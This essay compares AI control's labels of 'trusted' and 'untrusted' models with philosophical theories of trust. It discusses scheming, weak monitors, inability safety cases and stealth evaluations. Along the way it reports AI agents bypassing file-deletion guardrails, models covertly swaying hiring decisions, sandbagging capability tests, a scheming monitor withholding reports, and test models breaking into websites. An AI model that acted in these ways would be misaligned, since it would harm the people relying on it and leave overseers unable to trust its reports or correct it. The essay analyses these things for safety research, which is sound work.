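# Trusted and untrusted models in AI control, compared with philosophical accounts of trust

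## What "trusted" and "untrusted" mean in AI control

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can use an AI system safely even if it is working against them. Alignment researchers try to build systems whose goals match what their developers intended. Control researchers allow that this attempt may have failed without anyone noticing, and look for ways of using AI systems that would limit the damage if it has.

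For this purpose they sort AI models into two groups. A *trusted* model is one whose overseers are confident that it is not secretly working against them. An *untrusted* model is one for which they cannot rule this out. Both words mean less than they seem to. In ordinary speech "trusted" is praise for someone's character. In AI control a model usually earns the label by being too weak to deceive its overseers, and a capable model with excellent goals may never earn it. (Computer security has yet another use of the word, for a component whose failure could break the security of a whole system.)

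### Scheming and monitors

The worry behind both labels is *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. A model that openly refuses a task or botches it is not scheming, and its developers can usually see that something has gone wrong. A scheming model would behave well whenever that helped it keep its overseers' confidence, so its good record would be weak evidence about its goals.

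Published definitions of scheming vary in breadth. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on detecting real incidents from open sources, defines it as covert misalignment, where misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. Its examples include coding agents that bypassed guardrails against file deletion to reach their objective, destroying important files in the process. *SchemeArena* (2026), a paper on stress-testing AI agents, uses a narrower definition in its guidelines for annotators, which requires that the agent be pursuing a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power and deliberately hiding this. A coding agent that quietly deletes files to finish a job would probably not qualify under this second definition. The choice of definition affects how hard it is for a model to qualify as "trusted", because a model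 far too weak to carry out a long-term plan for power might still be able to conceal a shortcut. Control researchers mostly have the more serious, long-term kind of scheming in mind.

A *monitor* is a model that reviews another model's actions and reports suspicious ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that overseers examine a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell whether it is working as intended. They may find simple mistakes or unauthorised actions, and a finding can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

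Control research started from a setting in which a capable model does the work and a weaker model, the monitor, checks it. The capable model might be writing software by issuing commands to a computer. The monitor reads each command before it runs and passes anything worrying to a person. People are too slow and expensive to read every command themselves, but a small model is cheap enough to do so. However, if the monitor might also be scheming, it could recognise a dangerous command and keep quiet about it, so the overseers need a monitor that doesn't raise the same doubts as the worker.

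### Why trusted models tend to be weak ones

*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (Buck Shlegeris, 2023) proposed a way to find such a monitor and settled the vocabulary of "trusted" and "untrusted" models. Shlegeris credits Ryan Greenblatt with making the point first. The argument, as summarised on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Shlegeris works, is that the easiest way to be sure that an AI is not scheming is to note that it is too dumb to pull it off. The post itself uses "deceptive alignment", an older term for roughly the same thing as scheming.

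1. Developers want a plan for training, testing and deploying powerful models that stays safe even if some of those models are scheming.
2. To draw up the plan, they need to know which of their models might be scheming.
3. The most practical evidence comes from capability tests. Scheming takes strategic thinking and some awareness of one's own situation (how much of one's code people read before it runs, for instance). A model that cannot manage this kind of reasoning is very unlikely to be scheming.
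4. No other reliable method is currently available.
5. So the more capable a model is, the less confident its overseers can be that it is not scheming.
6. Overseers who go by capability tests will therefore end up with weak models that they trust and strong models that they do not.

The argument does not assume that scheming is likely. Shlegeris put the chance that it would be a notable problem before AI made human labour obsolete at under one half, and thought that high enough to plan for. The argument does assume that only capability tests can dependably show that a model is not scheming, which the post presents as a fact about the technology of its time. If someone finds another dependable way to show this, there is no longer a reason to pair "trusted" with "weak", as the post acknowledges.

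An early suggestion was that models trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants, might be so unlikely to scheme that nobody needs to test them. Shlegeris thought this kind of argument was reasonable but was unsure whether it succeeded in this case. A reader replied that people often hide their aims, and that a model trained to imitate human writing would learn to do the same. This reply also raises a problem for the capability tests, which measure whether a model can work out a deceptive strategy for itself. A model that had absorbed a strategy from its training text might not need to. It would presumably still need to apply that strategy to its own situation, so the tests still provide some evidence, but how much is an empirical question.

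Once overseers have sorted their models, they can combine three sources of labour. Untrusted models are smart and fairly cheap. Trusted models are less smart and extremely cheap. People are trustworthy enough for the purpose but expensive. One way to combine all three is to have a trusted model review commands and pass some of them to a person. Shlegeris listed two ways this could still fail: the monitor may miss a catastrophic command, or it may flag the command and the person may approve it. Shlegeris also considered how the abilities of the three might compare. The trusted model might be weaker than the untrusted one while both are below human level, or the untrusted model might have overtaken people while the trusted one has not. If the trusted model were more capable than people, there would be little reason to use people. Shlegeris guessed that by the time AI was speeding up the leading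 laboratories tenfold, untrusted models would be at about human level and trusted ones somewhat below it.

By late 2026, many monitors in use no longer fit this picture. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier AI agent, meaning one built on one of the most capable existing models, to monitor another. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and finally a human response. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and note that developers often build them from their own internal models. They list claims about monitoring that independent evaluators should test, including separate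 claims that the monitors would detect a rogue agent and that the monitors are trusted.

It makes sense to keep those two claims separate. A weak monitor's weakness is a reason to trust it, but also limits how much it can catch. A strong monitor may catch more, but its overseers can no longer cite weakness as a reason to trust it.

### What the overseers know and what the model is like

In the comments to the 2023 post, a reader asked whether "trusted" meant "aligned". Shlegeris answered that it meant being sure that a model is not so egregiously unaligned that it treats its overseers as adversaries. He used "unaligned" narrowly too, to mean trying to defeat safety measures in order to seize power. A model can therefore be aligned but untrusted, if it is capable enough that it could be a schemer but happens not to be one. No model should be both trusted and unaligned.

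The answer involves two separate questions, one about the model and one about the evidence that its overseers hold.

| | Overseers are confident that the model is not scheming | Overseers cannot rule scheming out |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not trying to defeat safety measures | Trusted. Usually a model too weak to scheme. | Untrusted, although in fact it is no threat of this kind. |
| The model is trying to defeat safety measures | There should be no such model. If there is one, the evidence misled the overseers. | Untrusted, and dangerous. Control measures exist for this case. |

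The label depends only on the columns, so calling a model untrusted does not imply that it has done or would do anything wrong. Overseers cannot look up which row a model belongs in, and if they could, they would have little use for the label. An unchanged model can therefore go from untrusted to trusted because someone has devised a better test. It can also become untrusted again if the test that cleared it turns out to have been too easy.

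The table fits the philosophical distinction between trust and trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the one trusted. Trust is justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the one trusted really is trustworthy. If overseers test a model carefully but still clear a schemer, their trust is justified but not well-grounded. The rule that no trusted model should be unaligned is therefore a standard for assigning the label, and whether trusted models meet it depends on the quality of the evidence. Overseers who cannot clear an aligned model, on the other hand, keep supervising it when they don't need to. Shlegeris called the reliance on capability tests a conservative strategy, and this unneeded supervision is a result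 of that caution.

Calling a model trusted also doesn't rule out dangers other than scheming. Another commenter on the post doubted that a model must be able to reason about its own goals to have bad ones. Shlegeris replied that the argument covered only deceptive alignment, in which a model uses its picture of the world to choose actions that will cause the bad outcome. He said that AIs might do harm through other mechanisms, which people should think about separately, and he supposed that deceptive alignment accounted for less than half of the total risk of AI catastrophe. A trusted model may therefore misunderstand its instructions, make gross errors, or have a harmful tendency from training that it doesn't try to hide.

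### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

Overseers who use a weak model as a monitor depend on it, but whether they trust it is a separate question. Philosophers usually begin their accounts of trust with *reliance*, the broader notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, in which to rely on something happening is to plan on its happening and work around the supposition that it will. This doesn't require believing that it will happen. Someone who has to cross an old footbridge plans on its holding, but may doubt at every step that it will. Likewise, overseers who keep only a few people on call, on the supposition that the monitor will pick out the commands worth reading, are relying on the monitor even if they have doubts about it.

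People can rely on nearly anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair not to collapse. It reports that many philosophers would not call either of these trust. Most hold that trust requires something more than reliance, but they disagree about what.

Annette Baier drew the best-known distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Baier's example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but they could not have complained that he had betrayed them, because they had never entrusted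 their punctuality to him.

Baier also observed that people can keep relying on others after trust has ended. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They are then relying on the poisoner's fear. In Baier's view, they have lost the expectation of goodwill, which is what trust adds to reliance.

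The test works well enough for ordinary cases, but it has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse, because they hope the teenager will learn to be responsible. If the car comes back dented, "betrayal" seems too strong, yet many people would say that the parents trusted their child.

Apply it to the weak monitor. Suppose that the monitor lets a dangerous command through because it did not understand what the command would do. Its overseers may be bitterly disappointed, but they are in the position of Kant's neighbours on the morning he slept in. By Baier's test they relied on the monitor and did not trust it. This puts the two vocabularies almost back to front. AI control reserves "trusted" for models that could not carry out anything like a betrayal, while for Baier there is no trust where betrayal is impossible.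 The models that could do something resembling betrayal are the ones that control researchers call untrusted. (Whether a machine could betray anyone in the full sense, as opposed to deceiving them, is a further question.)

### Three messengers

An example from outside computing shows the different reasons for relying on someone or something. A person has to send a secret letter across a city in an unsealed envelope and can choose among three messengers. The first cannot read. The second can read, but guards will search him at the gate and take any copy he has made. The third can read and will not be searched, but he is loyal to the sender.

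It may be sensible to rely on any of the three messengers. The sender can rely on the messenger who cannot read because he is unable to learn the secret, and his feelings about the sender hardly matter as long as no one else handles the letter. The messenger whom the guards search may want to sell the secret, but the sender counts on the guards to stop him. The sender relies on goodwill only with the loyal messenger, who is also the only one who can betray the sender in Baier's sense.

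A weak monitor is like the messenger who cannot read, and has the same limits. The messenger can still drop the letter in the river, and his illiteracy lasts only until someone teaches him to read. A strong untrusted model under review is like the messenger whom the guards search. He may be as loyal as the other messenger, but the sender has him searched because there is no way to find out. A model can be untrusted for the same reason even if it is aligned.

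A safe delivery looks much the same to the sender whether or not the messenger can read the letter. A man who only pretends to be illiterate can deliver a hundred letters safely while he waits for one worth selling. Control researchers who want a model that is too weak to scheme therefore test its capabilities, and give little weight to its record of good behavior.

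## How a model is judged too weak to scheme

To show that a model is too weak to scheme, overseers argue that causing serious harm by scheming requires certain capabilities, that tests can measure those capabilities, and that the model's results fall below the level at which it would become dangerous. They conclude that the model will not cause serious harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

A model is usually labelled "trusted" on the basis of the *inability argument*, which holds that the model is too weak to scheme. The argument is appealing because overseers don't have to determine the model's goals, just as a sender doesn't have to know the motives of a messenger who cannot read. However, they do have to rely heavily on their capability tests.

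### The argument as part of a safety case

Shlegeris made the argument in a few lines in 2023. A year later, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, worked out what a developer would have to show. Shlegeris was one of the colleagues, and many of the others worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and organised it around a product of three probabilities:

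P(harm from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

"Harm" here means any outcome the developer has specified as unacceptable. No factor can be larger than one, so a single small factor keeps the whole product small. If there is one chance in a thousand that a model can scheme at all, the total risk is at most one in a thousand, even if a model with that ability would certainly scheme and succeed. Balesni and colleagues did not expect developers to fill in real numbers, which they thought would very likely be miscalibrated. The formula mainly helps to keep track of which factor an argument is about.

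They proposed three main arguments. *Scheming inability* concerns the first factor: the model lacks the reasoning or situational awareness needed to scheme. *Harm inability* and *harm control* both concern the last factor. Under harm inability, the model could not cause the unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Under harm control, the model could cause that outcome if left alone, but safeguards would prevent it even if the model tried to defeat them. They thought the science was too young to support a main argument about the middle factor, whether a capable model would scheme, and gave evidence about alignment a supporting role.

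The difference between scheming inability and harm inability is important for monitors. A small model may be unable to sabotage a company by itself, but a scheming monitor could cause harm just by not reporting sabotage by a more capable model. Overseers who want to use a small model as a trusted monitor therefore need to show that it could not scheme, not just that it could do little damage alone.

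Even in 2024, the inability argument looked as if it might not hold for long. Balesni and colleagues wrote that frontier systems were on the verge of the reasoning that scheming requires, although so far only in a form that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort. The first threat they list is an AI that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities so that its developers class it as safer than it is, which would undermine the inability argument itself.

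### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

A team at Google DeepMind has carried the argument through with actual tests. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published their results in 2026, for seven models that were current in 2025. Their safety case begins from two capabilities that they consider necessary for causing severe harm by scheming:

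- *Situational awareness* is a model's awareness of itself and its circumstances, together with the ability to find out more and use what it finds. Phuong and colleagues assume that a schemer needs only a basic level of this.
- *Stealth* is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Here they assume that a schemer needs to match the top of the human range, which they set at the 95th percentile.

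The high bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Companies have long used code review, security monitoring and similar checks on their staff, and Phuong and colleagues argue that these have stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the firm. If developers oversee an AI at least as closely, and if the AI resembles a human employee in the ways that matter, it would need the skill of those few people to do the same. Because a schemer needs both capabilities, a developer can argue that a model is too weak to scheme by showing that it lacks either one.

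Each of the five stealth tests gives the model an official task, a secret side task and an automated monitor to avoid. The settings are ordinary office work, such as managing an inbox, answering customers or advising someone on a hiring decision. The researchers tell the model outright what its side task is, because they want to know whether it can carry out such a task secretly, not whether it would do so unprompted. The eleven tests of situational awareness place the model on a simulated computer and give it a job that it cannot finish until it notices a limitation in its own set-up that nobody has mentioned.

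A model passes a stealth test if it outperforms the top half of the people who tried the same test. The researchers used this threshold because they had too few human participants to estimate a 95th percentile. A model passes a situational awareness test if it succeeds in at least a fifth of its attempts. The safety case holds for the model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the eleven situational awareness tests.

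The following totals are counts of the passes in the published tables. The number of stealth tests varies by model because some models lack results for some tests.

| Model | Stealth tests passed | Situational awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 11 |
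| GPT-4o | 0 of 4 | 0 of 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 11 |

All seven models fall well short. Even an imaginary model that combined every pass in the table would pass only three of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests. On four of the awareness tests, no model succeeded even once in fifty attempts.

The stealth results were more uneven. In a test with a fallible monitor, people succeeded 56% of the time and no model reached 16%. In the long customer-service test, most models did no better than a simple program that followed all the rules and made no attempt at stealth. People only narrowly beat the best models in that test. Phuong and colleagues suspect this was because some participants did not take the long, complicated exercise very seriously.

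In the hiring test, participants picked the better of two applicants about 97% of the time when there was no saboteur. Gemini 2.5 Flash secretly steered them towards the worse applicant without raising suspicion in 45% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 43%. Human researchers in the same role succeeded in 32%, although the samples were too small to show that the models were really better. The models' strategies were not very clever, but they answered faster than the human saboteurs, so participants relied on them more. Slowing Gemini 2.5 Pro down reduced its success rate by eight percentage points. Phuong and colleagues concluded that swaying people under time pressure is surprisingly easy.

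The study's text and tables are inconsistent about Deep Think, the strongest Gemini model tested. According to the text, models averaged below 20 points out of 100 on the inbox test, but the table lists Deep Think at 65, against 76 for the best human participants. The table also shows that Deep Think passed the customer-service test, but the text omits this pass from its count of the stealth tests that any model passed. If the tables are right, the gap between the best model and people was much narrower than the discussion suggests, although still wide enough for the safety case to hold.

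### Where the threshold sits

Phuong and colleagues call the pass marks "inevitably somewhat arbitrary", and they tested the effect of changing them. The best model passed three situational awareness tests with a pass mark of 20%, and would have passed four with a mark of 10% or two with a mark of 40%. These totals are all far below the threshold of nine, so small changes to the pass marks will matter only once a model is passing seven or eight tests.

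The comparison with employees is a bigger assumption, and Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that differences between AIs and people could put the threshold in the wrong place. In their hiring test, for example, Gemini did as well as the human saboteurs partly because it typed faster, not because it was more cunning. A threshold based on human skill leaves out such advantages, which may let a model do damage with less stealth than a person would need.

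The human scores are also a shaky basis for comparison because they come from small groups. Five people set the score for the inbox test, another five for the customer-service test, seven for one of the email tests and eighteen for the other. A slightly more careful group of volunteers could have changed any of these scores.

By the statistical method that Phuong and colleagues used, a model that fails all fifty attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. A model with that rate would fail more than nine times in ten, so its overseers would have many chances to catch it before it succeeded, if they noticed the failures and acted on them. But a success rate of even a few per cent would be far too high if the harm could not be undone.

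Some failures on the tests reflect missing information more than inability. When the researchers told models about the relevant settings of their system, success rates on the awareness tests rose dramatically. The models could make the necessary changes but had not looked for the settings on their own. A result obtained with an uninformative prompt may therefore not carry over to a deployment where the instructions, or files the model reads while working, describe the setup. The researchers also tuned their prompts only for the Gemini models and reused the best ones for the other models, so they are less confident in those models' low scores.

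Phuong and colleagues deliberately made the tests easier than real scheming would be. A model that fails an easy test would presumably fail a hard one, so a failure is good evidence of safety. But a model that passes can handle an artificial exercise and may still be far from dangerous, so overseers lose their reason for calling it trusted while learning very little about whether it is dangerous.

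### Low scores from capable models

A low score doesn't show that a model is weak if the model did badly on purpose. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and Phuong and colleagues took no measures against it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes it from many other risks of misalignment, where the danger is that a model purposely does a task well. Redwood fears sandbagging on tasks that include tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of powerful models. A scheming model could therefore fail a capability test on purpose, be chosen as a trusted monitor because of its low score, and then deliberately monitor badly.

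Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, threatens to make the argument that a model is too weak to scheme circular. Test results support that argument only if the model was trying, and overseers can be sure it was trying only if they know it was not scheming. The problem is less serious for very weak models. To sandbag effectively, a model has to realise that it is being tested, work out which result would serve its goals, and fail believably. This takes much the same awareness and planning that the tests are designed to detect. A developer who tests a series of gradually stronger models would therefore expect to see some of these abilities before any model had enough of them to hide the rest.

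That expectation depends on abilities growing gradually. It also becomes less reassuring as models improve, because the first model that can hide its ability well may look much like its weaker predecessors. Results on other tasks can help. If a model completes long and difficult programming jobs but fails to notice a simple restriction on its own tools, its overseers have reason to ask whether it was trying. They would have no such reason if a small model did badly at everything.

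A model can also score badly because it refuses to take part. OpenAI's o1 refused the inbox test, and Phuong and colleagues rightly left its entry blank, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Partial reluctance is harder to spot, because a model that follows the instructions half-heartedly gets a low score that looks just like a weak model's.

Tests that leave the model more freedom make ability and inclination even harder to tell apart. Researchers may give a model a goal, tell it to pursue that goal strongly, and put it in a situation where scheming would help. In 2024 tests of this kind, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models recognised scheming as an option and took it. A model that schemes under these conditions has shown that it can, and that it will when told to put one goal above all else. If a model does not scheme, it may be unable or just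 unwilling, and unwillingness does not support an inability argument. A different prompt or further training could change a model's willingness without much changing its underlying abilities.

These results also show that models from 2024 could already do something that fits the definition of scheming, at least on instruction. Phuong and colleagues describe their models as having enough stealth for simple sabotage. They argue only that such models scheme too badly to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight.

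In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues object to how researchers study AI scheming, comparing the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their account, the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warn that research on scheming could go wrong in the same ways.

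Most of this criticism applies to claims that models *do* scheme. The inability argument is that a model can't, and a researcher who overestimates a model's cunning will only cause some unneeded supervision. Phuong and colleagues also avoid the complaint about anecdotes fairly well, since they use fifty attempts per test, human comparisons and pass marks that they state before applying them. The complaint about theory is a stronger objection to their work. They use "stealth" to mean success at five rather different office tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as people at one of them and far worse at another. If the five tasks don't depend on a single ability, the number of passes doesn't measure how close a model is to being dangerous. A model could excel at the one kind of stealth its job requires and still fail the other four tests.

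### Planning that needs to be written down

Many current models reason in writing before they act. This written reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, lets a model carry out plans that it could not manage otherwise, so whether it is "too weak" to scheme may depend on how long it can reason and on whether anyone reads what it writes.

Phuong and colleagues chose the more demanding version of the argument. The monitors in their stealth tests cannot see the chain of thought, because the safety case should hold even if a developer never reads it. The main weakness they found in 2025 was in long-range planning. Models could carry out a one-step stealthy idea, but could not put together a strategy over a hundred-turn task and adjust it as they learned. Longer reasoning might reduce this weakness.

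For stronger models, developers can fall back on the more modest claim that the model could plan something harmful only by writing out its plan where somebody would see it. Balesni and colleagues noted that scheming would be much easier to detect in systems that can reason only in readable language, and counted the ability to reason in hidden form, within a model's internal activity, as a feature of the most worrying schemers. This is still a kind of inability argument, but unlike an argument from weakness alone, it assumes that overseers read the right text at the right time and that the text contains the reasoning that led to the action.

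### Covert capabilities in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to rely on a claim of this kind during 2026. In February, on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities), Anthropic (2026) explained why it was publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The policy at the time required a written case about misalignment only for models above a certain level of ability in AI research, and Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 was below that level. But it found that ruling the level out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked, so it had committed to writing such reports anyway.

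Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 relies less on inability than Phuong and colleagues did. It starts with what earlier models and the training process would lead Anthropic to expect, then turns to the findings of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Its third claim is that the model could not have undermined this assessment, partly because it was not very reliable at complex tasks. The model's limited capability is therefore used to show that the evidence about its behaviour is sound, rather than to show that the model is safe.

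METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February and March versions of this report. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished evidence, and METR added evidence of its own, including its estimate of the model's *time horizon*. This is roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would take. METR used the estimate, which it had not collected for the review, to inform its view of what Anthropic's recent models could do and how inclined they were to cheat. Such general evidence is useful against sandbagging because a model has less reason to hide its ability in an ordinary programming task than in a test for scheming.

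Anthropic reported in April that it did not believe its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively obscured what they were doing.

By August, the claim came first in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic claims that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. The blogger thezvi summarises the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*: in tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of their chain of thought, disguising their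 actions and choosing when to misbehave.

Much of the rest of the case relies on this claim, because Anthropic treats not having found severe misalignment as evidence that there is probably none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to reveal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers initially see a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and their checks find nothing. If a misaligned model would reveal itself 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it hides well and would reveal itself just 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

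According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Anthropic's argument has a weaker conclusion than Shlegeris's and depends on more conditions. Shlegeris wanted models so limited that scheming was hardly a realistic possibility. Anthropic says only that the models it uses for demanding work are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it also relies on claims about their behaviour and its safeguards. These may well be good reasons to use such models with care, but they would not make Mythos 5 a trusted model in the original sense.

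Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. In some of these incidents, Claude models on a test had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. thezvi thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but points out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, and asks whether it would notice more serious misbehaviour.

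The objection is good, but it doesn't show that the models were better at hiding than Anthropic thought. They may have hidden nothing, because misbehaviour can also go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it. In the invented example above, not looking has the same effect as skilled scheming, since both make a misaligned model less likely to be found. So Anthropic could be right about what its models can conceal and still be too confident that it would have found a problem.

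Outsiders have had limited means of checking the claim. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but they cannot rerun the tests to see whether the models were trying.

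The claim that a model is too weak to scheme may already be harder to make for newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In its August report, Anthropic had relied on the models lacking similar abilities.

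None of this makes the older models more dangerous. GPT-4o passed none of the tests it took in 2025, and although better prompts or tools might improve its results, the model itself has not become more capable since. Overseers who want a monitor that is trusted because it is weak can still choose a model like GPT-4o, but it would have to check the work of models that are now far more capable.

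## Trust as a judgement of reliability

Overseers who call a model "trusted" because it is too weak to scheme are estimating a risk, whatever the model's motives. Some theorists think trust between people is a similar estimate, and the philosopher Karen Jones called their theories *risk-assessment* views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on these views, we trust people when we think the risk of relying on them is low, and people are trustworthy if they are willing, for any reason, to do what we rely on them to do. A babysitter who takes good care of the children only for the money would be as trustworthy as one who is fond of them.

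Like the vocabulary of AI control, these accounts leave out motives, so they fit it better than Baier's does. The fit is still loose, because the label "trusted" concerns only one of the ways a monitor can fail, while an estimate of its reliability covers all of them.

### Gambetta's threshold

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a well-known version of this view in 1988. He defined trust as a level of the subjective probability that one person assigns to another's doing a particular thing. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes the definition, which includes two conditions. The person makes the estimate before they can monitor the action (or whether or not they ever could), and the action affects what they themselves do. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote a companion passage in which Gambetta adds a threshold. He wrote that calling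 someone trustworthy implies that they are likely enough to do something beneficial, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them.

How likely is likely enough depends on the stakes. Elementary decision theory gives one simple way to set the threshold. Suppose that relying on someone brings a benefit B if they come through and a loss L if they don't, and that not relying on them brings neither. If p is the probability that they come through, relying on them is worthwhile when

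p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L).

p has to be above 50% if the loss is as large as the benefit, and above 99% if the loss is 99 times the benefit. A monitor could therefore be reliable enough for commands that might ruin an afternoon's work but far too unreliable for commands that might destroy a company's records.

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who modelled trust for artificial agents, thought that people also set a separate limit on the damage they will risk, and may refuse a gamble that exceeds it however small the probability of harm and however large the reward. Their main objection to Gambetta was that a single probability leaves out what people most need to know. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from her brother's school. The father will ask his son what the young man is like, rather than how probable an assault is, because the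 answer gives him grounds for an estimate and some idea of what to do about the risk.

In their own model, the degree of trust is the product of how strongly someone believes that another person will have the opportunity to do a task, is able to do it, and will actually do it. Suppose a customer is certain that two contractors will both have the opportunity. One is skilled but of doubtful honesty, and the customer puts ability at 0.95 and willingness at 0.6. The other is an honest beginner, rated 0.6 for ability and 0.95 for willingness. The degree of trust is 0.57 for both. The customer could improve the beginner's prospects by paying for training. Training would not make the first contractor more honest, and it might make any cheating harder to spot.

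Overseers face the same problem when a monitor fails to report something. A more capable model would help if the monitor lacks skill, but one of the same kind could make matters worse if the monitor might be withholding reports.

### Hardin's encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a theory that explains more fully why people prove reliable. In the definition that InterPARES Trust quotes from his 2002 book, I trust you because I think you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you your own interest in taking my interests into account. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*. For example, a shopkeeper who wants regular customers has a selfish reason not to cheat them. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, stresses that a strong interest in honouring someone's trust does not guarantee that a person will do so.

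A patient schemer would fit this description for a time, because wanting to stay in use would give it its own reason to do what its overseers want. But Hardin argued that even in an ongoing relationship, people cannot trust each other with things of very large value. His example was selling your house in return for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments for twenty years. The wish to continue a relationship protects us only while continuing is worth more to the other party than what they could gain by ending it. A scheming monitor might value letting one catastrophic command through more than all its future employment.

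Hardin also thought it pointless to speak of trust where there is almost no risk, as when someone obeys us at gunpoint. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, explains that the person with the gun is so certain of the other's interests that trust becomes irrelevant. By this reasoning, if we had a perfect demonstration that a model cannot scheme, it would be pointless to speak of trusting it not to scheme. Actual demonstrations are imperfect, so some risk remains, mostly that the overseers have misjudged the model's abilities. Hardin's theory is of little help with that risk because it is about the other party's interests. A closer parallel is third-party certification, such as a professional body's test of competence, which Hardin lists among the devices for relying on people we don't trust in any strong sense.

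Critics object that Gambetta and Hardin both describe reliability rather than trustworthiness. Gambetta does not try to distinguish the two. Hardin does try, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups his account with the theories on which motives matter, but argues that it fails. Its example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. He values the relationship and looks after enough of their interests to maintain it, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account, though the women would disagree if they knew his motive.

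A defender could grant this and reply that reliability is all we need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes *predictive* from *affective* trust. In predictive trust, we rely on someone and believe they will do what we are relying on them to do. In affective trust, we also think they ought to do it and expect them to do it for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed. Overseers mostly want predictions, so predictive trust might seem to be enough for them.

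But motives are useful even to someone who cares only about prediction. If we know why the employer treats his staff well, we can also tell when he is likely to stop. We could not learn this from a record of good treatment, however long.

### Two monitors with the same score

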